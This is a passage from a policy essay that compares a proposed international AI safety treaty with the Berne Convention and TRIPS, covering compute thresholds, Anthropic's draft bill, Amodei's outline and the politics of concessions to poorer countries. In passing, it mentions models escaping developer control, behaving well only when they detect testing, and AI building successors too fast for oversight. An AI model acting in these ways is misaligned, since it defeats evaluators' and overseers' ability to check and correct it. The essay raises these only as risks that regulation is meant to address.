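Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about one-hundredth the level of the leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). So a rule meant for a few giants can come to cover many smaller companies. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls tenfold, a model with that ability that once took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train takes 3 × 10²⁴ and escapes the rule. The AI Act addresses this by letting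 the Commission change the threshold and add individual models below it. A treaty would need a similar mechanism, because a number that only a full conference could change would soon be outdated.

#### A required procedure

A law can list the steps a developer must take instead of defining safety. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft relies on independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its models. Evaluators who find an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists must tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

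Compliance with such a rule is fairly easy to check, since an evaluator either registered or did not. But a company can complete every step and still release a dangerous model, for example because the evaluators had too little time or asked the wrong questions. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator who hopes for repeat business still has one.

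Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's work with the independent evaluator METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had compared such monitoring to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Monitoring without such penalties would be even weaker under a treaty, because a country that wanted to attract developers could approve lenient evaluators and still produce paperwork much like everyone else's.

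#### A required outcome

A law can also state the required result and leave the method to developers. Anthropic's draft takes this approach to blocking models. The government may block a model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

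The figures, though they look precise, describe a disaster that has not happened yet. To block a model before release, officials would have to show that the disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and a developer with good lawyers could dispute both. Anyone could count the deaths after a disaster, but blocking the model then would be too late to prevent them. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

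Outcome rules work better when a test can safely produce the outcome. For example, a 2024 Chinese technical standard requires providers to put at least 1,000 sample questions to a model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Such a test is possible because the harm the standard targets is the answer itself. A test cannot safely produce a harm like a pandemic, and a model might behave well in a test only because it detects that it is being tested.

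Liability is another kind of outcome rule, since it makes companies pay for harm without telling them how to avoid it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers liability to an approval system. New European rules on strict product liability apply from 9 December 2026. Liability works well for ordinary harms but poorly for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what any company can pay, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has no further reason for caution.

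A workable minimum standard would probably combine these methods. A compute threshold could determine which developers the rules cover, and a procedure could specify what they must do. The outcome test would then apply only when a government is deciding whether to stop a model. The AI Act in effect already does something like this. This combination would still require judgment, but it would limit the hardest judgments to a small number of models.

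### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for an American law on advanced AI. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or evaluators they license would test models, and other evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

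The outline also includes a speed limit, under which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. This is meant to keep AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can understand them. The limit is one of the easier parts of the proposal to check because it specifies a number of days, though officials would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable and which uses counted.

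Amodei's proposal is stricter than the company's October draft in some ways. It does not tie blocking to a fixed number of deaths. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei says a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the argument behind the charge, that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Sacks also says the plan does not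 work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

The arithmetic is sound and is a good reason to choose the threshold carefully, but it does not justify rejecting the whole proposal. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Congress could do the same. But some small models may be dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen point out. Exempting small companies therefore protects competition but reduces safety somewhat. A sensible compromise would be to exempt them from most of the paperwork but still require publicly funded tests for the worst dangers.

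Accusations of regulatory capture would matter even more in a treaty. Governments without leading developers may suspect that a common standard written in California would keep their companies from catching up. Amodei's commercial interest does not make the proposal wrong, but it would give other countries good reason to want someone else to write the standard.

So far the outline exists only in an essay. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law, although Stanton thinks the White House may respond coolly. Until Congress acts, American negotiators would have trouble promising other countries that American companies will meet duties no federal law imposes on them.

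### Whether a low floor is enough

The Berne Convention could start with undemanding rules because weak protection in one country didn't cancel the benefits of protection in another. If Norway protected French novels badly and Belgium protected them well, French authors earned less in Norway but still earned money in Belgium.

For the gravest AI risks, much more depends on the weakest member, so raising the worst performer to an ordinary level can reduce risk more than making the best performers excellent. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten countries have advanced developers, and the chance of releasing a catastrophic model is 1% a year in nine of them and 10% in the tenth. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one country releases such a model is about 18% a year. Making the nine careful countries ten times safer lowers that chance only to about 11%, because the tenth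 still accounts for nearly all of it. Bringing the tenth up to the others' current standard, with no change in the nine, lowers it to just under 10%.

Waiting for the minimum standard to rise would also be dangerous. Berne's members took 62 years, from 1886 to 1948, to make a copyright term of life plus 50 years a firm minimum. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low would require many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that the United States would probably need an international agreement. Lifland may be too pessimistic about how soon researchers will learn to make AI safe, but a timetable like Berne's would be too slow even under a far more optimistic forecast.

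A demanding minimum standard may also keep important countries out. Britain would probably have rejected a uniform copyright code in 1886, and the United States or China could reject a demanding AI treaty. If either stayed out, some of the most capable developers would be under no common rule. Berne's members could wait for the United States to join, but waiting is harder when the missing country already has leading AI developers.

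An AI treaty that follows Berne's approach should therefore keep its list of common rules short rather than make every rule weak. Countries with advanced developers would accept a few strict duties from the start: to test the most capable models for the gravest dangers before internal use and before release, protect the weights from theft, and report serious incidents to one another within days. Most other matters, including privacy, bias and political content, could be left to each country or start with loose rules that later conferences tighten.

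Countries without advanced developers could join on easier terms, since they add little to the risk at first. They would report incidents, secure any powerful models on their territory, and agree to take on the stricter duties as soon as a local developer crossed the threshold. As training becomes cheaper, developers in more countries will cross it, so the treaty would have to set out those duties before they had businesses to protect.

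## Who gained from common rules, and what the others were offered

Between 1967 and 2022, poorer countries also won easier terms under copyright and patent treaties, from cheap textbooks to permission to copy patented vaccines, but most of these concessions achieved little. The countries had asked for them because they expected common rules to cost them money. On patents, at least, the economic evidence suggests that many of them were right.

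### Why governments left alone choose different rules

A patent or copyright lets its owner charge more than they could if others were free to sell the same thing. The extra income pays for new inventions and books, but some people go without them because of the higher price. In a country with no foreign trade, the government would weigh the new products against the higher prices, and its own people would both get the products and pay the prices.

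When countries trade, the gain a government sees in longer patents depends partly on where the inventors are. Grossman and Lai (2002), in *International Protection of Intellectual Property*, model a "North" that invents more than the "South". Each chooses how long its patents last and must treat foreign inventors like its own. Suppose a new drug earns its patent holder $10 million a year in the South, and each dollar of profit costs patients there $1.50 because some can no longer afford the drug. An extra year of protection then costs Southern patients $15 million. Of that, $10 million is profit, which stays in the South if a Southern company invented the drug but leaves if a Northern company did. The longer patent also encourages research, but much of the benefit goes to Northern patients, and the Southern government has no reason to count their gains.

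The North has the same temptation to a lesser degree. Its companies make most of the inventions, so it keeps more of the profit, and its larger market has more influence on what companies everywhere develop. It therefore grants longer patents than the South, but their combined protection is still weaker than would be best for the two together.

A very small country has almost no influence on the world's inventors, so if it acts alone, its best choice is to grant no patents. If every country were that small and acted alone, none would grant patents. A treaty can solve this problem without making every country's law the same.

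### Why identical laws are not the goal

Suppose the best balance between new drugs and low prices requires the drug to earn $400 million in total, ignoring interest. Ten-year patents in both regions would achieve this, with $300 million coming from the North and $100 million from the South. So would a twelve-year patent in the North and a four-year patent in the South, with $360 million and $40 million. Patients lose $600 million in total either way, so identical laws aren't needed to reach the best balance. Nor do they guarantee it, since five-year patents in both regions would bring in only $200 million.

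The choice between equal and unequal patents determines how the cost is divided. Southern patients lose $150 million under the equal ten-year patents and $60 million under the unequal ones. Grossman and Lai conclude that "harmonization has more to do with distribution than with efficiency".

A treaty can also require too much protection. *The Political Economy of Intellectual Property Treaties* (Scotchmer, 2002) argues that trade negotiators count profit earned abroad as a gain but ignore what foreign consumers lose. Public research grants are often a better way to pay for inventions because they do not raise prices, but the country that funds them gets nothing back from the foreigners who benefit, while stronger patents abroad do bring money back. So even negotiators who care equally about their own companies and consumers may ask for more protection than the world needs. For example, if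 American sales alone would repay the cost of a new product, protecting it in Japan too raises Japanese prices without producing another invention.

When an invention is profitable only if two large markets protect it, each government might wait for the other to act. Common rules help in such cases, but these cases justify joint action on particular products rather than uniform law. The National Research Council's *Global Dimensions of Intellectual Property Rights in Science and Technology* (1993) found few welfare grounds for uniform rules, apart from avoiding economic conflict. TRIPS, adopted a year later, set minimum standards but no general maximum. *The Harmonization Myth in International Intellectual Property Law* argues that the wish to maximize rights explains such treaties better than a wish to make laws uniform.

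Newer estimates support the theory. *Trade, Innovation and Optimal Patent Protection* (Hémous, Lepot and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model to trade and patent data from 2015. When every government in the model acted alone, none offered any protection, and world welfare fell by 1.9%. The best joint arrangement raised it by 7.4%. Under that arrangement, the United States, Europe, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Russia and Mexico gave full protection, while China, India, Brazil and the rest gave none. Raising patent protection to the American level wherever it was weaker lowered world welfare by 0.65% if each person counted equally, and raised it by only 0.07% under a weighting that favors richer countries.

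### Who paid whom

McCalman (2001), in *Reaping what you sow*, estimated how much money TRIPS would move between countries. The estimate is based on where inventors choose to patent, because a company that pays the high cost of filing in Brazil must expect protection there to be worth at least that much. McCalman used a model of these decisions to value patents under existing laws, and then with each country's law raised to the TRIPS standard. A country's net transfer is the increase in what its residents pay to foreign patent holders minus the increase in what its own inventors earn abroad. The calculation holds the number of inventions fixed, so it leaves out any benefit from additional research.

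The United States gained the most. Scotchmer cites an earlier version of McCalman's estimates, in which TRIPS would have added $4.5 billion to the revenues of holders of American patents issued in 1988. Developing countries paid much of the cost, but Canada, Britain and Japan also paid a good deal. McCalman also found that higher prices would cause losses that benefited nobody, worth up to a fifth of the efficiency gains from the trade liberalization agreed in the same negotiations.

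World Bank figures from 2002 are larger. Weltagrarbericht's *East and South Asia and the Pacific (ESAP) Report*, part of an international assessment of agriculture, reproduces them:

| Country | Net change in patent income per year |
|---|---|
| United States | +$19 billion |
| Germany | +$6.8 billion |
| Japan | +$5.7 billion |
| Britain | +$3 billion |
| India | −$0.9 billion |
| Mexico | −$2.6 billion |
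| China | −$5.1 billion |
| South Korea | −$15.3 billion |

The World Bank's estimates show Japan and Britain gaining, whereas McCalman's show them paying. The estimates are therefore reliable about the largest winner but not about every country's position.

Lybbert (2003), in *On assessing the cost of TRIPS implementation*, argues that McCalman overstates the cost to developing countries, partly by assuming that they would not have strengthened their laws without TRIPS. The objection has some merit, since South Korea, Mexico, Thailand and several others had begun to allow patents on medicines by the early 1990s. But they did so under American pressure, so they still bore a cost, even if TRIPS was not the only cause.

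South Korea's position has since changed. Hémous and colleagues estimate that it now produces about a tenth of the world's innovations and protects patents for longer in practice than the United States does. So a country that loses from a rule at first may later want to keep it.

Economists disagree about the long run. McCalman (2005), in *Who enjoys 'TRIPs' abroad*, allowed for additional inventions and found that every country could eventually gain. Hémous and colleagues found that returning developing countries to the old patent rules would raise welfare by 0.48% in China, 0.20% in India and 0.15% in Russia, because patents there do little to encourage research worldwide. But all three gained more from lower tariffs since 1992 than they lost from the newer patent rules. Reversing both changes would leave China 1.5% worse off and India 3.3%. This supports the view that countries could gain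 from the wider trade bargain while losing from its patent rules, though not all the tariff cuts came from that bargain.

### Cheap textbooks that rarely arrived

Copyright had raised the same problem earlier, because newly independent countries imported most of their textbooks. At the 1967 Stockholm conference, India and other developing countries won a protocol to the Berne Convention. It let them shorten the copyright term to 25 years after the author's death, license translations after three years, and restrict copyright for teaching, study and research. They could pay foreign authors at local rates.

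The protocol failed. It was part of the revised convention, so a state could not accept the new rules on authors' rights without also accepting the protocol. British publishers in particular objected, and the main book-exporting countries refused to ratify. The revised rules never entered into force. A developing country could apply the protocol only to works from states that had accepted it, so it was nearly useless without the exporters.

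Developing countries could threaten to leave Berne for the looser Universal Copyright Convention, but a clause in that treaty denied protection in Berne countries to works from any state that left. In 1971, conferences in Paris lifted this penalty for developing countries and replaced the protocol with the more modest Berne Appendix.

The Appendix lets a developing country grant compulsory licenses, which allow someone to use a work without the owner's consent in return for payment. Suppose a university press in such a country wants to reprint a foreign physics textbook. Its government must already have filed a declaration, which it must renew every ten years. The press must ask the publisher for permission and can get a license only if the publisher refuses or cannot be found. It must also wait three years from the edition's publication and at least six months from its request. The three-year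 wait becomes five years for most other subjects and seven for novels. The press must pay normal royalties and generally cannot export its copies. If the publisher then sells the book locally at a reasonable price, the license ends.

Few countries have kept their declarations under the Appendix in force, and hardly any licenses are known to have been granted. The Appendix may have encouraged some publishers to sell cheap editions voluntarily, which would not appear in the count of licenses. But a press had little reason to apply for a license when it had to wait three years to reprint a science textbook and could lose its market as soon as the original publisher cut the price.

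### More time under TRIPS

TRIPS gave poorer countries longer to comply:

| Countries and rules | Original deadline | Later extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | January 1996 | None |
| Developing countries, most rules | January 2000 | None |
| Developing countries, patents on products they had previously excluded | January 2005 | None |
| Least-developed countries, most rules | January 2006 | 2013, 2021, then July 2034 |
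| Least-developed countries, patents on medicines | January 2006 | 2016, then January 2033 |

The extra time was probably the most valuable of the concessions, at least for countries with an industry that could use it. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. Its manufacturers could copy new drugs in the meantime, and they supplied most of the HIV medicine that donors bought for poor countries. From 1995, however, India had to accept patent applications for medicines and hold them in a "mailbox" for examination when the extra time ended.

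Many of the poorest countries gained much less. Several in French-speaking Africa belonged to a regional patent organization that already granted patents on medicines. Others were free to copy medicines but had no factories that could do so.

TRIPS also requires developed countries to "provide incentives" for their companies and institutions to transfer technology to least-developed countries, but it sets no amount and does not define technology transfer. Since 2003 developed members have had to report each year on these incentives, but many reports have listed ordinary aid projects or programs open to all developing countries. It is hard to name a technology that reached a poor country because of this requirement.

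### Medicines and the Doha Declaration

In 2000, a year of standard HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. Early in 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the drugs for $350 a year. TRIPS already allowed governments to issue compulsory licenses for patents, but those that considered it feared lawsuits and trade sanctions. Thirty-nine drug companies had sued South Africa over a law intended to make medicines cheaper, and they dropped the case only in April 2001, after worldwide protests.

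That November, WTO ministers meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health. They confirmed that each country could decide the grounds for compulsory licenses and what counted as an emergency. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) treats this argument for putting health before patents as a case in which developing countries changed how international rules worked.

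The Doha Declaration benefited countries that could make or import generic drugs. In 2007, for example, Brazil issued a compulsory license for the HIV drug efavirenz and bought an Indian version for about 45 cents a dose, down from about $1.60. The declaration gave governments political cover to use a power they already had, so the other side gave up little by accepting it.

Under TRIPS, a compulsory license still had to serve mainly the domestic market of the country that issued it, so a country without drug factories could not easily get a medicine from a country where it was under patent. In 2003 WTO members created a special system for such exports, and this became a permanent amendment to TRIPS in 2017.

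Only one order is known to have been completed under this system. Canada passed the necessary law in 2004, and the manufacturer Apotex developed a pill that combined three HIV drugs. In July 2007 Rwanda told the WTO that it wanted 260,000 packs. Apotex could not agree on terms with the patent holders, so it obtained a compulsory license from Canada that September. It then had to win a Rwandan tender. The first shipment left in September 2008 and the second a year later. The license covered 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year at two tablets a day.

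The people treated benefited, but the system was a poor answer to an epidemic because it required a new law, a willing company and separate steps in two countries for each order. Apotex said it would not repeat the process unless Canada simplified it. In 2021 Bolivia tried to buy COVID-19 vaccine from another Canadian company under the same system and received none.

Developing countries got one more concession during the pandemic. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending patents, copyright, designs and trade secrets for products used against COVID-19. In June 2022 WTO members agreed only to let eligible developing countries license vaccine patents without the owner's consent for five years and export as much of the output as they liked. The decision did not cover trade secrets, which a manufacturer may need in order to copy a complex vaccine. Members were supposed to decide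 within six months whether to include tests and treatments, but never agreed. By June 2022 the world already had more vaccine than it could use, and no country is known to have made vaccine under the decision.

### When the common rule was an exception

The Marrakesh Treaty took a different approach to address a shortage of accessible books. The World Blind Union estimated that publishers made fewer than a tenth of books available in forms such as braille, large print or audio. Copyright made the shortage worse because a charity in Spain that made a braille edition under a Spanish exception often could not legally send a copy to Argentina, where another charity had to transcribe the same book.

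In 2009, Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay proposed a treaty that the World Blind Union had drafted. The version states adopted in 2013 requires members to let approved organizations make accessible copies without the copyright owner's permission and send them to one another. Most copyright treaties require a minimum level of protection, but this one requires members to limit it.

The Marrakesh Treaty now covers more than 120 countries, and libraries use it to exchange accessible books across borders. It does not fund new copies, so readers of languages with few accessible books still have little to borrow. Even so, it has delivered more than the Berne Appendix did, partly because a Spanish charity can send books abroad without seeking a license for each title, and Spain cannot block the export. It also helped that publishers sold few books in braille and so had little income to lose.

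### Who would pay for limits on AI

TRIPS required few changes in American law and brought American patent holders billions of dollars. A limit on the most capable AI models would have nearly the opposite effect. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in research. American companies could lose time and revenue during that wait, while a country without leading developers would lose almost nothing. The countries with the most power to create an agreement would therefore bear much of the initial burden.

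They would also gain safety, but so would everyone else. Suppose a delay costs the United States $20 billion and prevents $50 billion of expected harm, of which only $15 billion would have fallen on Americans. The delay is worthwhile for the world but not for the United States alone. Grossman and Lai describe a similar problem with patents, where every country has a reason to provide too little protection, but the country that invents less has a stronger reason. With AI limits, the country with the leading developers has the stronger reason to do too little. If China also has leading developers, each country could accept a delay in exchange for the other's. A country without leading developers has no such delay to offer, though it might contribute money.

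The finding that identical laws are unnecessary applies only partly to AI. Twelve years of patent protection in one region can make up for four in another because inventors add together their profits from both. Strict safety testing in one country does not make up for weak testing in another in this way, because the gravest AI risks depend heavily on the least careful country.

Some AI rules would distribute burdens more like TRIPS did. Limits on exporting chips or publishing model weights fall mainly on countries trying to catch up, and may protect the leaders' profits as well as everyone's safety. Those countries have good reason to ask for something in return, and some bargaining power. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers, four of them among the world's 500 most powerful. Abungu and colleagues point out that such countries may also host data centers, adapt published models or supply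 the human feedback that developers use in training. They also ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. The argument that development depends on such AI could weaken limits on it, much as the health argument weakened patents.

### Offers of chips, access and training

So far the international promises are vague. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list a UN resolution on building AI capacity, a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary ways to pay for it, and China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Voluntary funding is an even weaker promise than the TRIPS clause on technology transfer, which was at least worded as an obligation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also argue that export controls make countries less willing to take part in safety governance. This is plausible, although China, as the main target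 of American chip controls, would clearly benefit if the argument were accepted.

Chips would be the most attractive offer to many governments, and the riskiest. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, announced in 2022, could perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk, in about ten months at 40% of their maximum speed. A country that receives several thousand can therefore become one whose developers the treaty most needs to control. It could also resell them. Offering chips makes sense only if the recipient accepts the strict duties before the chips arrive.

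Access to models is safer because the developer can run the model on its own computers, keep the weights secret and block users who try to misuse it. But the recipient depends on a foreign company and that company's government. When the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, they were unavailable for nearly three weeks. A foreign hospital that relied on them could have done little about it. A treaty could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a fixed amount of access and allowing suspension only on narrow grounds. It could also borrow the form of the Marrakesh Treaty and require members to exempt certain uses, such as medical care, from their export restrictions.

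Training officials and engineers carries the least risk and directly helps a country test models and investigate accidents. But it is slow, and some of the people trained will leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Few governments would accept training alone in exchange for giving up a chance to develop advanced AI.

Leading states should specify amounts and dates for whatever they offer, and recipients should be able to use it without asking permission each time. For example, a promise of a million hours of computing a year for public health research is easy to check, and researchers can start using the hours at once. A promise to "encourage cooperation" could achieve as little as the technology transfer clause did.

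### Why delay is a worse concession for AI

During a ten-year grace period in copyright, foreign authors lose only some income in one country, and their rights there take effect when the period ends. But an exemption of the same length from AI safety rules could allow a catastrophe that later compliance would not repair.

The danger also grows during the exemption. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods halve that requirement every year. After ten years it takes about 10²³ operations, one-thousandth as much. A country that could not have built the model when the treaty began might then build it easily, while still exempt. Foreign developers might also move there to avoid the rules. A similar exemption benefited patients as well as India's drug industry, but cheap copies of medicines are much less dangerous than untested AI models.

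A ten-year exemption might also last longer than ten years. TRIPS originally gave least-developed countries until 2006 to comply with most of its rules, and after three extensions they have until 2034. WTO members gave up little by agreeing to this because these countries bought few patented products. A country that had built an AI industry under an exemption would have even more reason to ask for an extension, and refusing might drive it out of the agreement.

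India's mailbox for patent applications suggests a better way to phase in AI rules. India had to start recording applications in 1995, though it did not have to grant the patents until later. An AI agreement could likewise require every member to register large data centers and training runs from the first day, while phasing in less urgent duties. If a country lacked the staff to test a powerful model, the leading states could pay for outside evaluators, and the model would stay unreleased until the evaluators had finished.

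## How intellectual property was tied to trade

Many developing countries expected to lose money from the patent rules in TRIPS. They signed it anyway because it came in one package with access to the markets where they sold their clothes, crops and electronics. American companies and officials had spent about ten years tying intellectual property to trade, because the older treaties gave them almost no way to penalize a country that tolerated piracy.

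### A court that nobody used

Since 1948 the Berne Convention has allowed either side in a dispute between members to take it to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails. Members have been able to opt out of this clause since 1967. No state has ever brought a case under it.

Suppose publishers in country A lose $20 million a year to pirates in country B. A's government would have to decide that the money was worth a public lawsuit against a friendly state, then wait several years for a judgment. It would also have to prove that B had broken the treaty, which would be hard if B had a good copyright law that its police ignored, because Berne says little about enforcement. If A won and B did nothing, A could appeal only to the UN Security Council, which would not act on a copyright dispute.

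Many of the places that American companies complained about in the 1980s, including South Korea, Singapore and Indonesia, did not belong to the Berne Convention. The United States did not join until 1989, so it could not have sued under the convention before then. Patent owners were worse off, because the Paris Convention does not specify which inventions a country must patent, and in 1988 about half its members granted no patents on medicines themselves.

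Abbott (2025) explains in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World* that trade law attracted companies because many developing countries depended on exports of farm goods and raw materials. These countries would be less inclined to break a promise about patents if doing so could hurt those exports.

### From WIPO to the trade talks

American companies first sought stronger patent protection through WIPO. Beder's *Suiting Themselves* (2006) reports that Pfizer and IBM spent the 1970s and early 1980s trying to win support for stronger protection, but failed to persuade WIPO that high patent standards were needed. Each WIPO member has one vote, and developing countries, which held most of the votes, wanted weaker patents. At a conference to revise the Paris Convention, which met four times between 1980 and 1984, they asked for the power to give a local company an exclusive license to an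 unused patent, which could have barred even the patent's owner from using the invention in that country. The conference ended without an agreement. Legal Anthology's *The TRIPS Negotiations*, an introduction to the recollections of two Swiss negotiators, attributes the move into trade talks to repeated failures of this kind.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade before the WTO, suited the companies better. Its members also decided by consensus, but they reached it by exchanging concessions, and a country with a larger market had more to offer. GATT also already had a procedure for withdrawing concessions from a member that broke its commitments.

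GATT was due to start a new round of talks in September 1986. That March, Pfizer, IBM and other American companies formed the Intellectual Property Committee to get intellectual property onto the agenda. Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group, lists 13 founding members, including General Motors, Monsanto and Warner Communications. The US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, liked the idea, but companies in Europe, Japan and Canada were not asking their governments for the same thing. Edmund Pratt, who ran Pfizer, recalls in a speech published as IATP's *Intellectual Property Rights and International Trade* that the Trade Representative suggested joining forces with the main European and Japanese business federations, and that the three groups drafted standards together.

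The talks opened in Punta del Este, Uruguay, with a mandate to discuss "trade-related aspects" of intellectual property. India and Brazil took this to mean little more than counterfeit goods. They held to that reading until April 1989, when the participants agreed to negotiate general standards. By then the business groups had given negotiators a detailed draft. GRAIN's *Negotiating IPR between coercion and dialogue part two* argues that from 1990 the main question was how far the final agreement would depart from that draft.

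Pratt had good reason to credit business, but the US government also had its own motives. The country was running a trade deficit of more than $100 billion a year, Congress wanted action against foreign competitors, and American films, software and medicines sold well abroad.

### Section 301 and the watch lists

Before the talks finished, the U.S. Congress took two steps to adapt an existing law for punishing unfair trade practices.

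| Year | Law | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Trade Act, Section 301 | The president may restrict imports from a country whose practices unfairly burden American trade |
| 1984 | Trade and Tariff Act | Weak protection of intellectual property counts as such a practice; duty-free preferences depend partly on protection |
| 1988 | Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act | "Special 301": the Trade Representative must name the worst offenders every year and act to a deadline |

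The 1984 amendments also made clear that the government could open a case on its own initiative. This helped companies that feared reprisals in the country they were complaining about.

Under Special 301, the Trade Representative names any "priority foreign countries" each spring and has 30 days to decide whether to investigate them. An investigation normally lasts six months but can be extended by three. During that time the two governments negotiate, and if they fail to agree, the United States can impose tariffs. In 1989 the Trade Representative, Carla Hills, added two milder categories to the one Congress had required. She put eight countries on a "priority watch list" and 17 on a "watch list", and named no priority foreign countries. Listing carries no penalty, but it alerts a country's exporters that one may follow. The United States gives up almost nothing by listing a country.

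For the United States, threatening to withdraw trade preferences was often more practical than threatening to raise tariffs. Its Generalized System of Preferences lets many products from developing countries enter duty-free. GATT members had promised one another not to raise tariffs above agreed levels, but these preferences were voluntary, so the United States could withdraw them with much less legal risk. In 1992, it suspended them for about $60 million of Indian exports, mostly medicines and chemicals, because of India's patent law.

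Much of the evidence came from the industries concerned. In 1985 a new coalition of American copyright businesses estimated that piracy in ten countries cost its members $1.3 billion a year. Such estimates can easily be too high. Suppose pirates sell a million cassettes at $1 each, and the authorized version costs $10. The lost sales come to $10 million if every buyer would have paid full price, but only $1 million if one in ten would have. A government facing sanctions had good reason to ask which assumption lay behind the figure, but could seldom change the outcome by asking.

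### South Korea and Brazil

The pressure worked quickly in South Korea. Its 1957 copyright law protected foreign works only under a treaty or if they were first published in Korea, and the country had joined no copyright treaty. Local firms could therefore legally reprint American textbooks. Korean patents covered methods of making a medicine but not the medicine itself, so a competitor could sell the same drug if it used a different method to make it.

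In November 1985 the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 case against Korea without waiting for a company to complain. Korea was selling the United States about $10 billion of goods a year, roughly a third of its exports, and also relied on American troops for its defense. The two governments settled in the summer of 1986, before any tariff took effect. By October 1987 Korea had a new copyright law with a term of life plus 50 years, a separate law on software, patents on medicines and chemicals, and membership of the Universal Copyright Convention.

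The settlement led to a dispute with the European Community, because Korea had promised American companies special protection for some of their existing inventions. The Community asked for the same protection and did not get it, so it suspended Korea's trade preferences at the start of 1988. The most-favored-nation clause in TRIPS later prohibited such exclusive treatment. Korea's better statutes also did not immediately stop shops from selling pirated goods, and in 1989 the United States put Korea and seven other countries on its first priority watch list.

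Brazil held out for much longer. It granted no patents on medicines, and in June 1987 the American drug manufacturers' association filed a complaint. In October 1988 the United States imposed 100% tariffs on Brazilian paper products, certain drugs and consumer electronics. These goods had been earning Brazil about $39 million a year, less than half of one percent of its exports to the United States, which totaled around $9 billion.

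Brazil complained to GATT that the tariffs broke trade law, while its own refusal to patent medicines broke no treaty. GATT members agreed to set up a panel of experts, but the panel never ruled. In June 1990 a new Brazilian government promised to introduce a patent bill, and Washington lifted the tariffs. The Brazilian Congress passed the law in May 1996, almost nine years after the complaint against Brazil, and by then TRIPS already required such a law.

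A separate dispute over computers went faster. In November 1987 the United States threatened tariffs on $105 million of Brazilian goods, partly because Brazil had refused to let local companies license Microsoft's operating system. Brazil enacted copyright protection for software the next month, though the bill had been before its Congress for a year.

Korea and Brazil both depended heavily on the American market, so dependence alone does not explain why they responded differently. Korea's authoritarian government could pass a law quickly. Brazil had just returned to civilian rule, and its drug makers had allies in Congress. The size of the threat may also have mattered, since Korea feared losing a large part of its trade, while Brazil could tolerate losing $39 million.

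### The Uruguay Round bargain

Pressuring countries one at a time was slow and annoyed allies. The Uruguay Round, the trade talks that began in Punta del Este, offered a way to bind all the participating countries at once.

The previous round had ended in 1979 with a set of optional codes, and most developing countries had signed few of them. An optional code on intellectual property would have attracted mainly countries that already protected it. The new round therefore ended in a "single undertaking", under which a state had to accept nearly all the agreements or none. *Revisiting the TRIPS negotiations* (Taubman and Watal, 2015) describes TRIPS as an integral part of that package. A country that wanted to join the WTO to help its clothing exports also had to accept the patent rules.

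Countries could not realistically stay with the old arrangement. The original GATT ended a year after the WTO opened, and its guarantees of market access ended with it. A country that refused the package would have had to negotiate access to the American and European markets separately, with Section 301 still in force.

Developing countries got something in return. Rich countries agreed to phase out, over ten years, the quotas they had used since 1974 to limit clothing and textile imports. They also accepted the first serious limits on farm subsidies and cut their average tariff on industrial goods from 6.3% to 3.8%. But importing countries could leave 49% of their textile trade under the old restrictions until the last day of 2004, whereas developing countries had to comply with most of TRIPS by January 2000.

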